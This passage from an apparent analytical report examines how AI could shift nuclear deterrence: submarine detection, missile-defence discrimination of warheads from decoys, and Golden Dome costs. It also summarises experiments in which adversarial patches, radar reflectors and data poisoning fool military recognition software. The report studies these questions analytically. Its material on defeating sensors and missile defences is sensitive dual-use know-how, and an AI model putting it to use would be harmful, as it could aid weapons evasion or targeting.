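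In these bastions, the defender can use seabed sensors, mines, aircraft and drones against the attacker's submarines. The longer a submarine searches for an SSBN, the more likely it is to pass one of the defender's sensors. If both searches are random, the chance that the defender finds the intruder first is the defender's detection rate divided by the sum of the two sides' rates. If the defender has enough sensors to find an intruder three times as fast as the intruder would find an SSBN, it has a 75 percent chance of being first. An SSBN that is already being followed can also lead its follower past a known sensor.

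AI may help the defender more in these waters. The defender can use fixed sensors to record the same stretch of sea for years. Because it knows which of its own vessels were there, it can label the recordings and train recognition software on them. An attacker that visits occasionally gets much less data. The defender's drones also have shorter journeys, can recharge at stations nearby and don't need to be silent.

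Stefanick concludes that protection for SSBNs is very likely to improve faster than the threats to them. His argument relies more on geography and logistics than on faster design, and it has two weak points. First, he expects sensors and data processing to advance at the same pace on both sides. If the defender's AI were years behind, its seabed network might miss the attacker's newest submarines and drones. Second, the defender has to keep control of the air and sea surface above its bastions, which it might lose in a long war. The argument also applies less directly to the United States, which relies on quiet submarines and a large ocean instead of escorts. Stefanick thinks the United States could adopt similar protection near its bases, but only if it significantly changed how it thinks about SSBN security.

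### The case for transparent oceans

Analysts who expect the oceans to become transparent base that expectation on large networks of sensors. In September 2025, City St George's, a university in London, published a forecast that the oceans may become as transparent to sensors by the 2030s as the skies became to radar in the twentieth century. In that forecast, AI would locate submarines using transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels. According to Breaking Defense (2024), algorithms already combine acoustic clues from scores of scattered sensors. In RUSI's *Transparent Sea* (2024), the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal argues that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but more data than people can sort. If he is right, AI would address the main bottleneck even if no new sensor cables were laid.

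The Washington think tank CSBA also warns that some new detection techniques do not depend on the noise a submarine makes, so making submarines quieter would not protect them. Computers could compare the normal sound of waves and marine life with sensor measurements to detect where a hull reflects or blocks that sound. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether submarines can stay ahead of drones indefinitely, given how fast rivals and industry are changing.

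Large networks would overcome some of Stefanick's objections. Suppose two sensors cover the same water and each gives a false alarm in one test out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in only one test out of a million. But if each detects a real submarine half the time, requiring both to agree means they catch it only a quarter of the time. An attacker can do better by pooling the raw recordings before deciding whether a submarine is there. Stefanick accepts this, but notes that it requires much more communication, which the defender can disrupt.

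The comparison with radar also understates how hard submarines are to find, because aircraft stand out against a mostly empty sky, while sound in the sea bends, scatters and mixes with other noise. Acoustic simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) indicate that warming will shorten sonar ranges in most of the areas studied, which may cancel some of the gains from better signal processing.

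The case that the ocean will become transparent is much stronger near coasts. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a Chinese network in the western Pacific with five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space. The network could make those waters dangerous for American submarines, but that would also protect Chinese SSBNs there, as Stefanick's argument implies. CSBA likewise warns that seabed systems could make "coastal areas" far more hazardous. Covering the American patrol areas would be a vastly larger project, and the United States would see much of it being built.

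As with radar satellites, the surprise is more likely to come from later software. A state could openly build a network to protect its coast or find attack submarines, and an update could then allow the network to detect SSBNs as well.

Even if Sanchez and Stefanick are right about the next few decades, today's new submarines will serve longer than that. An article from the Naval Submarine League says Columbia-class SSBNs will remain in service until 2080. Stefanick's detailed forecasts cover about 20 years, and a study described in ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) looked 30 years ahead.

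### How soon the defender could respond

A navy can install better signal processing on its existing sonar without a rival noticing, so this is a real case of the hidden-software example. Quieter hulls take many years to design and build. They may also achieve little, because a submarine already close to the background noise gains less and less from further quieting. Stefanick expects changes in SSBN design to reduce detection ranges only slightly over the next 20 years. Even an AI that could design a perfect hull overnight would therefore help the defender less than one might expect.

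Other countermeasures are quicker. An SSBN can slow down at once or move to a new patrol area. Stefanick estimates that the voyage north from Hainan to the Bohai Gulf takes two weeks at 5 knots. AI could plan the route in minutes, but the voyage would still take two weeks. The submarine's missiles must also be able to reach their targets from the new area.

A noise-making decoy may need only a recording of a real SSBN and an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow water, the high frequencies that would distinguish a decoy from a submarine fade with distance, so a hunter often has to come closer to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hunter meets one decoy for every ten hours of searching and needs ten hours to investigate it. The search then takes twice as long, and the 180 days in Stefanick's example become 360. If AI cut each investigation to one hour, the search would take 198 days,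 and the defender would need ten times as many decoys to restore the 180-day delay. Stefanick thinks generative AI would improve decoys but not revolutionize them, because recordings already work fairly well.

Drones can serve submarines as decoys and escorts. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises the Surrogat, a large underwater drone with a range of about 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine, search with active sonar and draw hunters away. Stefanick could not confirm whether it is operational. If a navy already had a suitable drone, AI could shorten the work on navigation and sound recognition, but building a fleet and training crews to operate with it would still take years.

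The table gives rough response times for a state that already operates SSBNs. These times are inferred from what each countermeasure requires, except where the last column names a source. All judgements about what AI could shorten are also inferences.

| Countermeasure | Response time | What AI could shorten | What would still take time | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower speeds, new patrol areas | Hours to weeks | Planning | Sailing, briefing crews | Stefanick for the two-week voyage; otherwise inference |
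| Simple sound decoys | Months | Creating and testing sounds | Manufacture, sea trials | Inference |
| Escort and decoy drones | 2 to 5 years with an existing design | Navigation and recognition software | Manufacture, trials, training | Inference |
| Seabed sensors in home waters | About 5 years | Choosing sites, analysing data | Making and laying equipment | A Chinese plan of 2017, cited by Stefanick |
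| Quieter parts in existing submarines | Several years | Finding noise sources, designing parts | Waiting for refits, installation | Inference |
| A new class of SSBN | 10 to 20 years | Design and simulation | Construction and trials | Inference, consistent with Soviet experience |

Suppose AI makes design and software work five times faster, and this work takes up half of a three-year drone programme and a quarter of a 16-year submarine programme. By Amdahl's law, the drones would be ready after 1.8 years and the submarines after 12.8. AI would save more time on the submarines, but the two countermeasures would still arrive 11 years apart.

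The defender could take several of the quicker measures before knowing exactly how the attacker had improved its sonar. Slowing down makes a submarine quieter, whatever software the attacker uses. Searching behind an SSBN as it leaves port may reveal a follower even if the defender knows nothing about its equipment. Decoys are riskier because they have to match the attacker's detection method. A loudspeaker that imitates a submarine would probably not fool a system that detects submarines by how they reflect or block background noise, so a defender could deploy many decoys and still be exposed.

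## Engineering studies of missile defence against decoys and new delivery systems

A missile that survives a first strike, whether on a truck or in a submarine, still has to get its warhead to a target. Interceptors give the attacker a last chance to stop it, so the first strike doesn't have to be as thorough.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a strike has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and so about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. If interceptors stop 80 percent of the surviving missiles, each of the original 50 has only a 1 percent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does rises to 61 percent. Without the strike, the same interceptors would have about one chance in 70,000 of stopping all 50. A missile defence that would be hopeless against an intact arsenal can therefore matter a great deal against the remains of one. (These figures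 assume that interceptors fail independently, which is doubtful.)

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) assesses whether the United States could stop one North Korean intercontinental missile, or ten launched in quick succession, at any time in the next 15 years. Its panel of scientists and engineers concludes that American capabilities are low and will probably remain so. The panel left out Russia and China, whose forces are larger and more sophisticated. But the study is also relevant to disarming strikes, because one to ten missiles is roughly what might remain of a bigger force after a very successful strike. The panel warns that the planned American stock of interceptors would be much larger than the number of Chinese missiles likely to survive a US first strike, which gives China a reason to build more missiles.

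### Three phases of flight

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. An interceptor that hits the missile during this boost phase stops all its warheads and decoys at once. But an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air usually has to start within about 500 kilometres of the intercept point, so most launch areas deep inside Russia or China are out of reach.

Interceptors in orbit avoid this problem, but each one spends nearly all its time out of range. The attacker therefore needs a great many to be sure that one is always close enough. The American Physical Society's estimates depend on how long the missile's engines burn and on whether anyone gets 30 seconds to decide before firing:

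| Missiles launched together | Liquid fuel, no decision time | Liquid fuel, 30 seconds | Solid fuel, no decision time | Solid fuel, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 500 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 5,500 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum numbers, which hold only if every interceptor works, the missiles use no countermeasures and the system leaves Alaska and some northern American cities undefended.

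According to the study, machine learning might help the attacker estimate a missile's path and decide whether to fire, though nobody has measured by how much. The table gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. If AI could make the decision instantly, the attacker would need 16,000 interceptors instead of 36,000 against ten solid-fuel missiles. The attacker would then be trusting software to fire weapons over another nuclear power's territory with no time for a person to check. A defender that replaced liquid-fuel missiles with fast-burning solid-fuel ones would more than cancel this reduction, and the main Russian and Chinese mobile missiles already use solid fuel.

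The defender also benefits from launching its missiles together. Orbital motion brings fresh interceptors into range after about 200 seconds, so a constellation built to stop one missile could engage ten if they were launched further apart than that. A strike that disrupted the defender's command network might therefore cut the number of interceptors needed by a factor of ten, even if it destroyed no additional missiles. AI could help plan a coordinated salvo, but a standing order specifying when surviving crews should fire could also coordinate one.

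**Midcourse phase.** For the next 20 to 30 minutes, the warhead coasts through space with everything else the missile has released. The only American system deployed to protect the country from intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, works in this phase. It has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each carrying a kill vehicle, a small homing craft that destroys its target by hitting it. Because the interceptors are unreliable, the United States would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, so all 44 would be enough for about ten objects.

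The terminal phase, from the warhead's re-entry into the atmosphere to its arrival, lasts less than a minute. Air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors for this phase have to be close to whatever they protect, so they can cover a city or a base but not a country, and the attacker can aim at a place that has none. AI can't do much about this because the interceptor's speed sets the limit.

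Missile defences have done better against shorter-range missiles. The American Physical Society estimates that Israeli and American systems stopped 60 to 80 percent of the ballistic missiles Iran fired at Israel in April 2024, not counting those that failed on their own. Even at 80 percent, the chance of stopping all five missiles in a group of five would be only about one in three. Intercontinental warheads also travel more than twice as fast as these missiles, and decoys can accompany them in space.

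### Telling warheads from decoys

Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The defender can make balloons that resemble the warhead, or hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it resembles a decoy. It can also make every object look different, so the attacker has no standard appearance to search for.

Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, co-chaired the American Physical Society's study. According to her 2016 work, which the study cites, the objects come into view of a kill vehicle's infrared sensor only about a minute before impact and remain points of light until the last few seconds. Software that recognises trucks by their shape would therefore have almost no information about shape to use.

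AI would have to tell warheads from decoys by how each object's brightness and radar echo change over time. It might be very good at this, especially if it could combine infrared and radar measurements from the whole midcourse phase. In 2012 the US National Academies recommended a system that would combine them, with several high-frequency radars along the missiles' likely paths. The United States has not built it, and current kill vehicles can receive only limited data from other sensors. Better analysis would therefore be of limited help until new sensors and communication links are in place.

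Training the software would also be a problem. The United States carried out 20 intercept tests of the midcourse system from 1999 to 2024, and 11 succeeded. As of 2021, none had included complex countermeasures. When testers used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and gave the interceptor advance data on which to expect. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, so developers would have to train AI mainly on simulations of decoys they had imagined. A rival's decoys may be different, and the software might misidentify them with high confidence.

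Firing more interceptors would not solve this. If each has a 55 percent chance of hitting the object it aims at, as in the tests, and failures are independent, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of four hits. But if there is also a 20 percent chance that all of them aim at a decoy, the overall chance of hitting the warhead falls to 77 percent, and extra interceptors could not raise it above 80 percent.

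A successful first strike, however, makes it easier to sort warheads from decoys. Suppose five missiles survive and each releases one warhead and ten balloons. At four interceptors per object, an attacker that can't tell them apart needs 220 interceptors. If AI rejects 80 percent of the balloons, 15 objects remain and the attacker needs 60. If the AI also wrongly rejects 2 percent of warheads, it still has about a 90 percent chance of rejecting none of the five. With the same error rate, an attacker hunting 100 launchers on the ground had only a 13 percent chance of finding them all.

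AI can also help missiles get past defences. It could search through thousands of combinations of shape, coating and spin to find decoys and disguises that look alike to a given set of sensors. But the defender has to know what those sensors measure, and the designers of the first Polaris decoys got this wrong. AI might also plan evasive manoeuvres for a missile's upper stages, or steer a gliding warhead around known interceptor sites. A simpler countermeasure is a nuclear explosion at high altitude, which can disrupt radar tracking over hundreds of kilometres. The American Physical Society thinks even North Korea could use this method.

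The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* is just as pessimistic about midcourse interception, but it relies on the study that Grego co-chaired, so it adds little independent support. The Pentagon's testing office is somewhat more favourable, saying the midcourse system has demonstrated that it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Both judgements could be correct because they concern different decoys.

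### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger American missile defence, now called Golden Dome. That May he said it would take three years and cost $175 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The official estimate is now $185 billion over ten years.

The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports a new schedule that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, gave in September 2026. By 2028, the first stage should link existing systems to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on national leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, depends on new technology such as directed-energy weapons and better sensors. Protecting leaders is partly a defender's task, because it helps the United States retaliate, but interceptors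 bought for that purpose could also be used against a rival's surviving missiles.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates a cost of $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The office priced a system that would do what Trump's order asked for, because the Pentagon had not shared its plan. "I know nothing about what they're actually building," the office's David Mosher said, as quoted in Federal News Network's *Golden Dome cost estimate draws Pentagon pushback* (2026). Guetlein dismisses the estimate for much the same reason. The two figures cover different systems over different periods, so neither disproves the other.

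Interceptors in orbit account for $743 billion of the budget office's total. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, the office assumed 7,800 of them, enough to engage ten missiles launched at about the same time. Each would cost $22 million and last about five years, so maintaining the constellation for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Launches would account for less than 5 percent of the cost, so to save much money, AI would have to make the satellites cheaper, not just the rockets. Even this system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack.

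The United States may never build the orbital layer. Guetlein told Congress in April 2026 that it might not be in the final design, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026). He has said that the difficulty is producing the interceptors affordably in large numbers, not the technology. Twelve contractors have since passed ground tests, and flight tests should begin in 2027. Funding is also in doubt. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that the next $18 billion was unlikely to come through. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reports that Guetlein warned the effort would probably end without more money.

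Supporters of a larger system see it as a response to weapons that rivals are already building. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* cites the manoeuvrable weapons that Russia and China are fielding and says that even a moderate attack would overwhelm 44 interceptors. Russia developed several of those weapons to get past American defences, so each side can describe its own programme as a countermeasure to the other's.

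### What each side has to spend

For missile defence, the cost-exchange ratio is

(interceptors needed per missile × cost of one interceptor) / cost of one missile

A ratio of 10 means that the attacker has to spend $10 to cancel each dollar the defender spends on missiles. With one interceptor per missile, Pimpale's illustration works out as follows:

| Case | Missile | Interceptor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
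| No AI | $1 million | $10 million | 10 |
| AI makes only the interceptor cheaper, by a factor of 100 | $1 million | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| AI makes both cheaper, by a factor of 10 | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 |

An equal cut leaves the ratio unchanged, however large it is. Even in the second case, the defender could recover with decoys. If each missile released ten balloons that the attacker could not tell from the warhead, and the attacker fired four interceptors at each of the 11 objects, the ratio would rise from 0.1 to 4.4. (This ignores the cost of the balloons.)

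The simplest reason AI might cut the cost of interceptors but not missiles is a long AI lead that the defender could not close by buying or copying the technology. Interceptors may also have more room to get cheaper. Kill vehicles are complicated, slow to build and prone to quality-control failures, all problems that AI might reduce, whereas long-range missiles are a mature product. A constellation of thousands of interceptors would also allow mass production. However, missiles and interceptors both need rocket motors, guidance and electronics, so a method that makes one cheaper should usually help with the other. A forecast that AI will make military hardware cheaper is therefore not enough without a reason why the defender's factories would miss out.

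The real cost ratios for orbital interceptors are far higher than 10. The American Physical Society estimates that the 5,500 interceptors needed to stop ten liquid-fuel missiles would cost $100 billion to $180 billion, or $10 billion to $18 billion per missile. It estimates that an extra missile would cost about $20 million. The ratio is therefore 500 to 900, which the study rounds up to 1,000. The budget office's constellation would cost about $17 billion per missile before replacements, a ratio of about 860, although the office assumed much cheaper launches. The tenfold cost cut that Pimpale forecasts would leave the attacker far behind, even if the defender's costs did not fall.

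But these ratios leave out the first strike. If that strike destroys 95 percent of the defender's missiles, the defender has to buy 20 for one more to survive, at a cost of $400 million. SpaceX planned to build and launch Starlink satellites for about $3 million a tonne, less than a tenth of what the study assumed. At that price, 5,500 interceptors would cost about $10 billion, or $1 billion for each missile they could stop. The ratio would then be 2.5. Against solid-fuel missiles, which require 36,000 interceptors, it would be about 16.

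These lower ratios understate the attacker's costs, because the attacker also has to pay for finding and striking the other 19 launchers. According to the study, no Pentagon programme has ever achieved such commercial savings across a whole system, and cheap commercial satellites may not be reliable enough. Still, interceptors look far less hopeless against what survives an effective strike than against an intact force. If the ratios did fall to single figures, it would matter very much whether AI cut both sides' costs or only one side's.

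### How much warning the defender gets

The defender would have years to watch a large orbital constellation take shape. The American Physical Society expects one to take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long again to improve significantly. Flight tests and thousands of satellites would be hard to hide. The defender could also work out from the satellites' orbits which launch sites they could cover. For example, if every interceptor stayed within 45 degrees of the equator, none could reach missiles leaving Russia's present launch sites. The budget office assumed near-polar orbits, which would cover much more of the world.

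Golden Dome's second stage is due ten years after Trump's order. In the 1960s the United States fielded simple decoys four years after the intelligence estimates that prompted them, and multiple warheads after nine. A rival that started in 2025 and moved at either speed would be ready in time. According to a 1999 US intelligence assessment, Russia and China had already been working on countermeasures for decades.

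Penetration aids would probably be the quickest countermeasure for a state that already has some. AI could shorten the design work, but decoys that imitate a warhead may still need flight tests, which the attacker can watch. A balloon that hides the warhead might need only ground tests, which the defender could run in secret.

**More missiles and warheads** take longer, especially if the defender has to build new launchers. Adding warheads to missiles that have room for them would be faster. A missile that released three warheads instead of one would triple the midcourse system's targets, but would make no difference to interceptors that hit it during its boost phase. AI would save relatively little time on either measure, since most of the work is production.

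**Other routes** include gliders, cruise missiles, underwater drones and weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit. They take longest to develop, as Avangard, Burevestnik and Poseidon showed, but once a state has developed them, it only has to build more. They differ in which interceptors they avoid. A glider can stay below the midcourse system's reach, but it still needs a large rocket to launch it, which exposes it to boost-phase interceptors. Cruise missiles and underwater drones avoid both types of interceptor.

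The defender could also attack the constellation, perhaps while the first interceptors were going into orbit. This might be quick, but it could start the war that the defender's arsenal is meant to prevent. Interceptors in orbit would also be powerful anti-satellite weapons, so the attacker could use them against the defender's early-warning satellites.

As with radar satellites and seabed sensors, the defender is much less likely to notice later improvements. Interceptors last five years in the budget office's plan, so about 1,600 would need replacing each year, and the attacker could introduce a better model without increasing the number of satellites. New software for distinguishing warheads from decoys would be even harder to detect, although the attacker could not test it against the real decoys until the defender fired them in a war.

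## Experiments on machine recognition against camouflage and decoys

How well an attacker's software recognises launchers despite nets, paint and dummies affects how many warheads the attacker needs and how many launchers it misses. Researchers can measure this kind of recognition, at least for ordinary vehicles, by training a program to recognise tanks, trucks or cars, disguising the vehicles and counting the program's mistakes.

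An adversarial example is the altered input in an adversarial attack. The change may look meaningless to a person. For example, a patch of coloured blobs on a car's roof can stop a program from reporting the car, even though anyone could see it. In digital deception, a researcher edits the image file, while in physical deception, someone puts a patch, a net or a reflector on a real object before the sensor records it. A trick transfers if it also works against a program other than the one it was developed against. Retraining means training the program further on examples of the trick so that it makes fewer mistakes.

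Computer scientists use "attacker" for the side that fools the software. In a hunt for launchers, that side would be the defender, so "hider" and "finder" are less confusing terms.

### Four recent tests

Stein, Eker and colleagues (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026) used ground-level photographs of military vehicles under branches, nets and multispectral camouflage (covers meant to hide them from several kinds of sensor). Woo and Lee (*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, 2026) put printed patches on and around real cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, 2026) worked mostly with simulated aerial images, then photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles. For radar, Lemeire,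 Law and colleagues (*SAIPAS*, 2025) used a public dataset of military radar images to simulate the effect of reflectors on and near a vehicle.

Some of the scores are in mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well software both locates objects and names them correctly. A score of 57 therefore does not mean that the software found 57 percent of the vehicles.

| Test | Task | Deception | Before | After |
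|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Locate and name military vehicles from the ground | Real field camouflage | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP |
| Woo and Lee, digital | Find cars from above | Patches pasted into images | 56.2 mAP | 6.0 to 10.9 mAP (random patches: 20.0 to 39.7) |
| Woo and Lee, physical | Find cars from above | Printed patches | Normal confidence | 20 to 75 percent of normal confidence |
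| Shrestha and colleagues, simulated | Find vehicles from above | Roof decals | All detected | 3 to 7 percent missed (control decals: 1 to 5 percent) |
| Shrestha and colleagues, physical | Find model vehicles from above | Printed decals | 21 of 21 detected | 21 of 21 detected |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Name vehicle types in radar images | Simulated reflectors | 99.6 percent correct | 69.1 percent of correct answers became wrong (random placement: 7.4 percent) |

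### Nets and patches

The camouflage in the first test lowered the software's score by about 30 points, although the people who applied it presumably knew nothing about the software. Branches and nets had the most effect because they break up a vehicle's outline. Multispectral covers, which leave more of the outline visible, had less. But these were close-up pictures in which the vehicles were usually easy to see, and the software mainly failed to tell similar types apart. That kind of error would help a launcher only if the attacker had too few warheads to hit everything that might be a launcher.

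Simple obstruction explains much of the patches' effect, although they were designed to exploit the software. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random pattern on the roof reduced mAP by nearly three quarters as much as the optimised pattern did. For patches on either side of the car, the share was a little over a third. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. The confidence scores support this, but the mAP figures for the roof patch do not. Shrestha and colleagues calculate that between half and nine tenths of their decals' success against detectors came from simply having a decal there.

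Physical deception is less reliable than digital deception. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reported that many altered images still fooled a classifier when seen through a phone camera. Overhead detectors have proved harder to fool. CSET's *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* tested printed patches in desert scenes and found them far harder to use successfully than in earlier settings. Gavin Hartnett worked on both that test and RAND's 2022 report on adversarial attacks, so their similar conclusions are not independent. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) found that patches could be easier to detect than the objects they were supposed to hide.

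The two physical tests of 2026 seem to disagree, but they used different software and different patches, so both results could be right. Woo and Lee's roof patches cut the software's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of normal in a side street, though one patch left it at 75 percent in a car park. These are not rates of missed cars, because a program may still report a car at reduced confidence. Shrestha and colleagues had no successes in 21 pairs of photographs. With so few pairs, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3 percent, above the 12.1 percent they got in simulation. They also had one success in two usable pairs taken from closer range, and they draw no conclusion about full-size vehicles outdoors.

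Woo and Lee's work also shows why AI might not shorten every stage of developing a disguise. In digital images, patches around the car reduced detection confidence the most, but printed patches worked better on the roof. A hider relying on simulation alone would have picked the wrong design, and discovering this required tests with printed patches, real cars and a drone.

Printed patterns work less well from farther away, unlike a roof, which hides a launcher equally well from any height. In simulation, Shrestha and colleagues' decal defeated one program in 69 percent of near-overhead images from 19 to 30 metres up, but in under 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Images don't capture details smaller than a pixel. A two-metre decal is about 36 pixels wide in their simulated images, but would be only about seven pixels wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels. At that resolution, the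 software would also have fewer pixels to recognise a launcher from.

### Radar images and underwater sound

Radar recognition looks more fragile, at least in computer tests. The reflectors in the radar study turned more than two thirds of correct answers into wrong ones when the designer didn't know the radar's viewing angle, and 99.2 percent when the designer knew it exactly. A defender with good space tracking might know the angle fairly well. Reflector arrangements designed to fool one recognition program also fooled some others. One designed against AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9 percent of the time, but MobileNetV2 was much more resistant.

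These figures count vehicles that the software assigned to the wrong type, not vehicles that it failed to notice. A bright reflection might even attract an analyst's attention. The simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. A crew that moved its launcher might also have to set up the reflectors again. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar system.

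Purely digital tests give similar numbers for a much easier task. In *SRAW-Attack* (2026), three standard ways of altering radar image files fooled eight programs 70 to 73 percent of the time on average. The alterations relied on full knowledge of each program and on changing the files directly, which a defender hiding a launcher normally can't do.

There is less evidence on underwater sound. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) used a mathematical model of sound waves to show that someone could fool a classifier by changing its physical surroundings, without touching its data. A survey, *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), describes a method that added noise to the training data and improved recognition by 8.9 points of mean average precision (mAP). That method was for sonar images used by underwater robots, so the result is weak evidence about listening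 for a distant submarine.

A shortage of training data may hamper the finder more underwater than on land. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) notes that collections of real ship noise contain far more examples of some classes than of others, and recordings of a rival's newest SSBN are presumably among the rarest. Retraining is also harder because, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), representative examples of deceptive sounds are difficult to generate. The hider has an easier job if, as Stefanick thinks, a recording of its own submarine already makes a fairly good decoy.

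### What retraining recovers

Stein and colleagues also tested how well the side searching for vehicles could respond to camouflage. They used a generative image editor to add artificial foliage, nets and covers to photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, then trained the recognition software on the edited images. Its score on real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 13 of the 30 points lost to camouflage, while its score on uncamouflaged vehicles stayed about the same. Drawing black bars across the training photographs recovered nearly six points, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

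The software had not trained on any photographs of real camouflage. A finder can therefore start to counter a camouflage net before the hider has used it, just as a defender can deploy decoys before it learns of a particular threat.

This worked badly for multispectral camouflage, which the image editor had apparently learned little about. Training on the editor's pictures lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers adapted the editor using 14 real examples, the score rose to 79.8. The test set had only 69 images, so the exact gain is uncertain. But the result suggests that a new kind of camouflage is useful while it stays secret, and that a handful of leaked photographs could make it much less useful.

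Retraining doesn't always succeed. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025), a vehicle disguise still fooled a detector 75.6 percent of the time after retraining. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of radar recognition, notes that retraining often requires a larger network, which takes more computing to run.

### Several rounds

One round of retraining doesn't show whether patches or detectors would win a long contest. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) studies repeated rounds, in which researchers design a patch, retrain the detector against it, and then design a new patch against the retrained detector. According to the study, if too many training images contain patches, the detector may treat the patch as part of the object and give more false alarms.

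The game of Go offers a cleaner example. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers repeatedly trained one program to beat another and then retrained the loser. The final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had met, but a program trained this way could still be vulnerable to new attacks. If recognition software behaves the same way, new camouflage may still fool it after old camouflage stops working. Both sides can learn more easily in Go than they could with real camouflage, though, because they can play as many games as they like and always learn the result.

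Reynolds (2023), in *Coevolution of Camouflage*, simulated camouflaged prey alongside predators that learned to find them. The competition could produce both effective camouflage and predators skilled at seeing through it, so the simulation does not show that either side generally wins.

Public studies give more information about accuracy than about how long a round would take in practice. Stein and colleagues retrained a fairly small detector for about 65,000 steps, which would probably take hours or days. Checking the artificial images by eye would add to that time. The hider's round is longer because someone has to make and deliver the nets.

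Suppose, using invented figures, that a hider takes two months to design a camouflage net and four to make and distribute it, and starts designing the next one as soon as a net is in use. The finder takes a month to notice each new net and a week to retrain. Each net then works for about 37 days out of 182, or 20 percent of the time. If AI makes design and retraining eight times faster, the share rises to about 24 percent. The hider gains slightly because design takes up a third of its cycle, whereas most of the finder's delay comes from noticing the new net, which is no faster in this example.

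That gain is not worth much if the attacker can choose when to strike, because the attacker can wait until the current camouflage net has stopped working. The hider would do better to hold a new net back until a crisis, an option Fetter and Sankaran mention, because the attacker might then have only days to retrain.

### What each side doesn't know

Most of these experiments give the hider information it would lack in reality. Woo and Lee's designer knew everything about the detector. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much it helps to know exactly what picture the sensor will take. When they designed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated images, every decal defeated the recognition program. A single decal for all vehicles and views succeeded in 42 percent of the same images.

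Researchers in a laboratory also see immediately how well each attempt worked, while a defender gets no such feedback from the attacker. The defender can test a new pattern on its own recognition software, and better AI would make that software a better stand-in for the attacker's. But the radar results show that a pattern that fools one program may not fool another.

The side searching for launchers lacks good images for training its recognition software. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) says that developers of military software often have only small, sensitive sets of images, and that public sources offer little variety. Civilian pictures are an imperfect substitute because software trained on them may perform poorly on military vehicles, according to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection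 and Recognition* (2026). A major power will have far more pictures of its rival's launchers than any university has, but nearly all of them will show peacetime behaviour.

The hider controls much of what those pictures show, so it may be able to corrupt the finder's training data, which computer scientists call data poisoning. *AutoDetect* (2025) is about ways to detect data poisoning in military recognition software, and Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, uses simulated data to compare it with adversarial examples. A nuclear defender could try a physical version, for example by fitting every launcher with the same conspicuous but useless cover in peacetime and removing the covers in a crisis.

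Staged displays of covered launchers might mislead recognition software, which often relies on shortcuts, meaning features that happen to identify an object in the training pictures. Software that had learned to look for the cover could miss a launcher without one. According to the study of successive patches, the same effect can arise when patches appear too often. The case for staged displays is still an inference from how such programs learn, and public experiments with them seem to be scarce. An analyst who saw one launcher without its cover during maintenance might also guess the trick.

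Defenders could also use faked pictures. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) discusses a hypothetical case in which artificial images of rocket launchers mislead an opponent about their number and location. Such images might confuse an attacker that collects pictures from the internet, but they would do little against one that relies on its own satellites, unless the defender could get into the satellites' data.

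### Fooling several sensors

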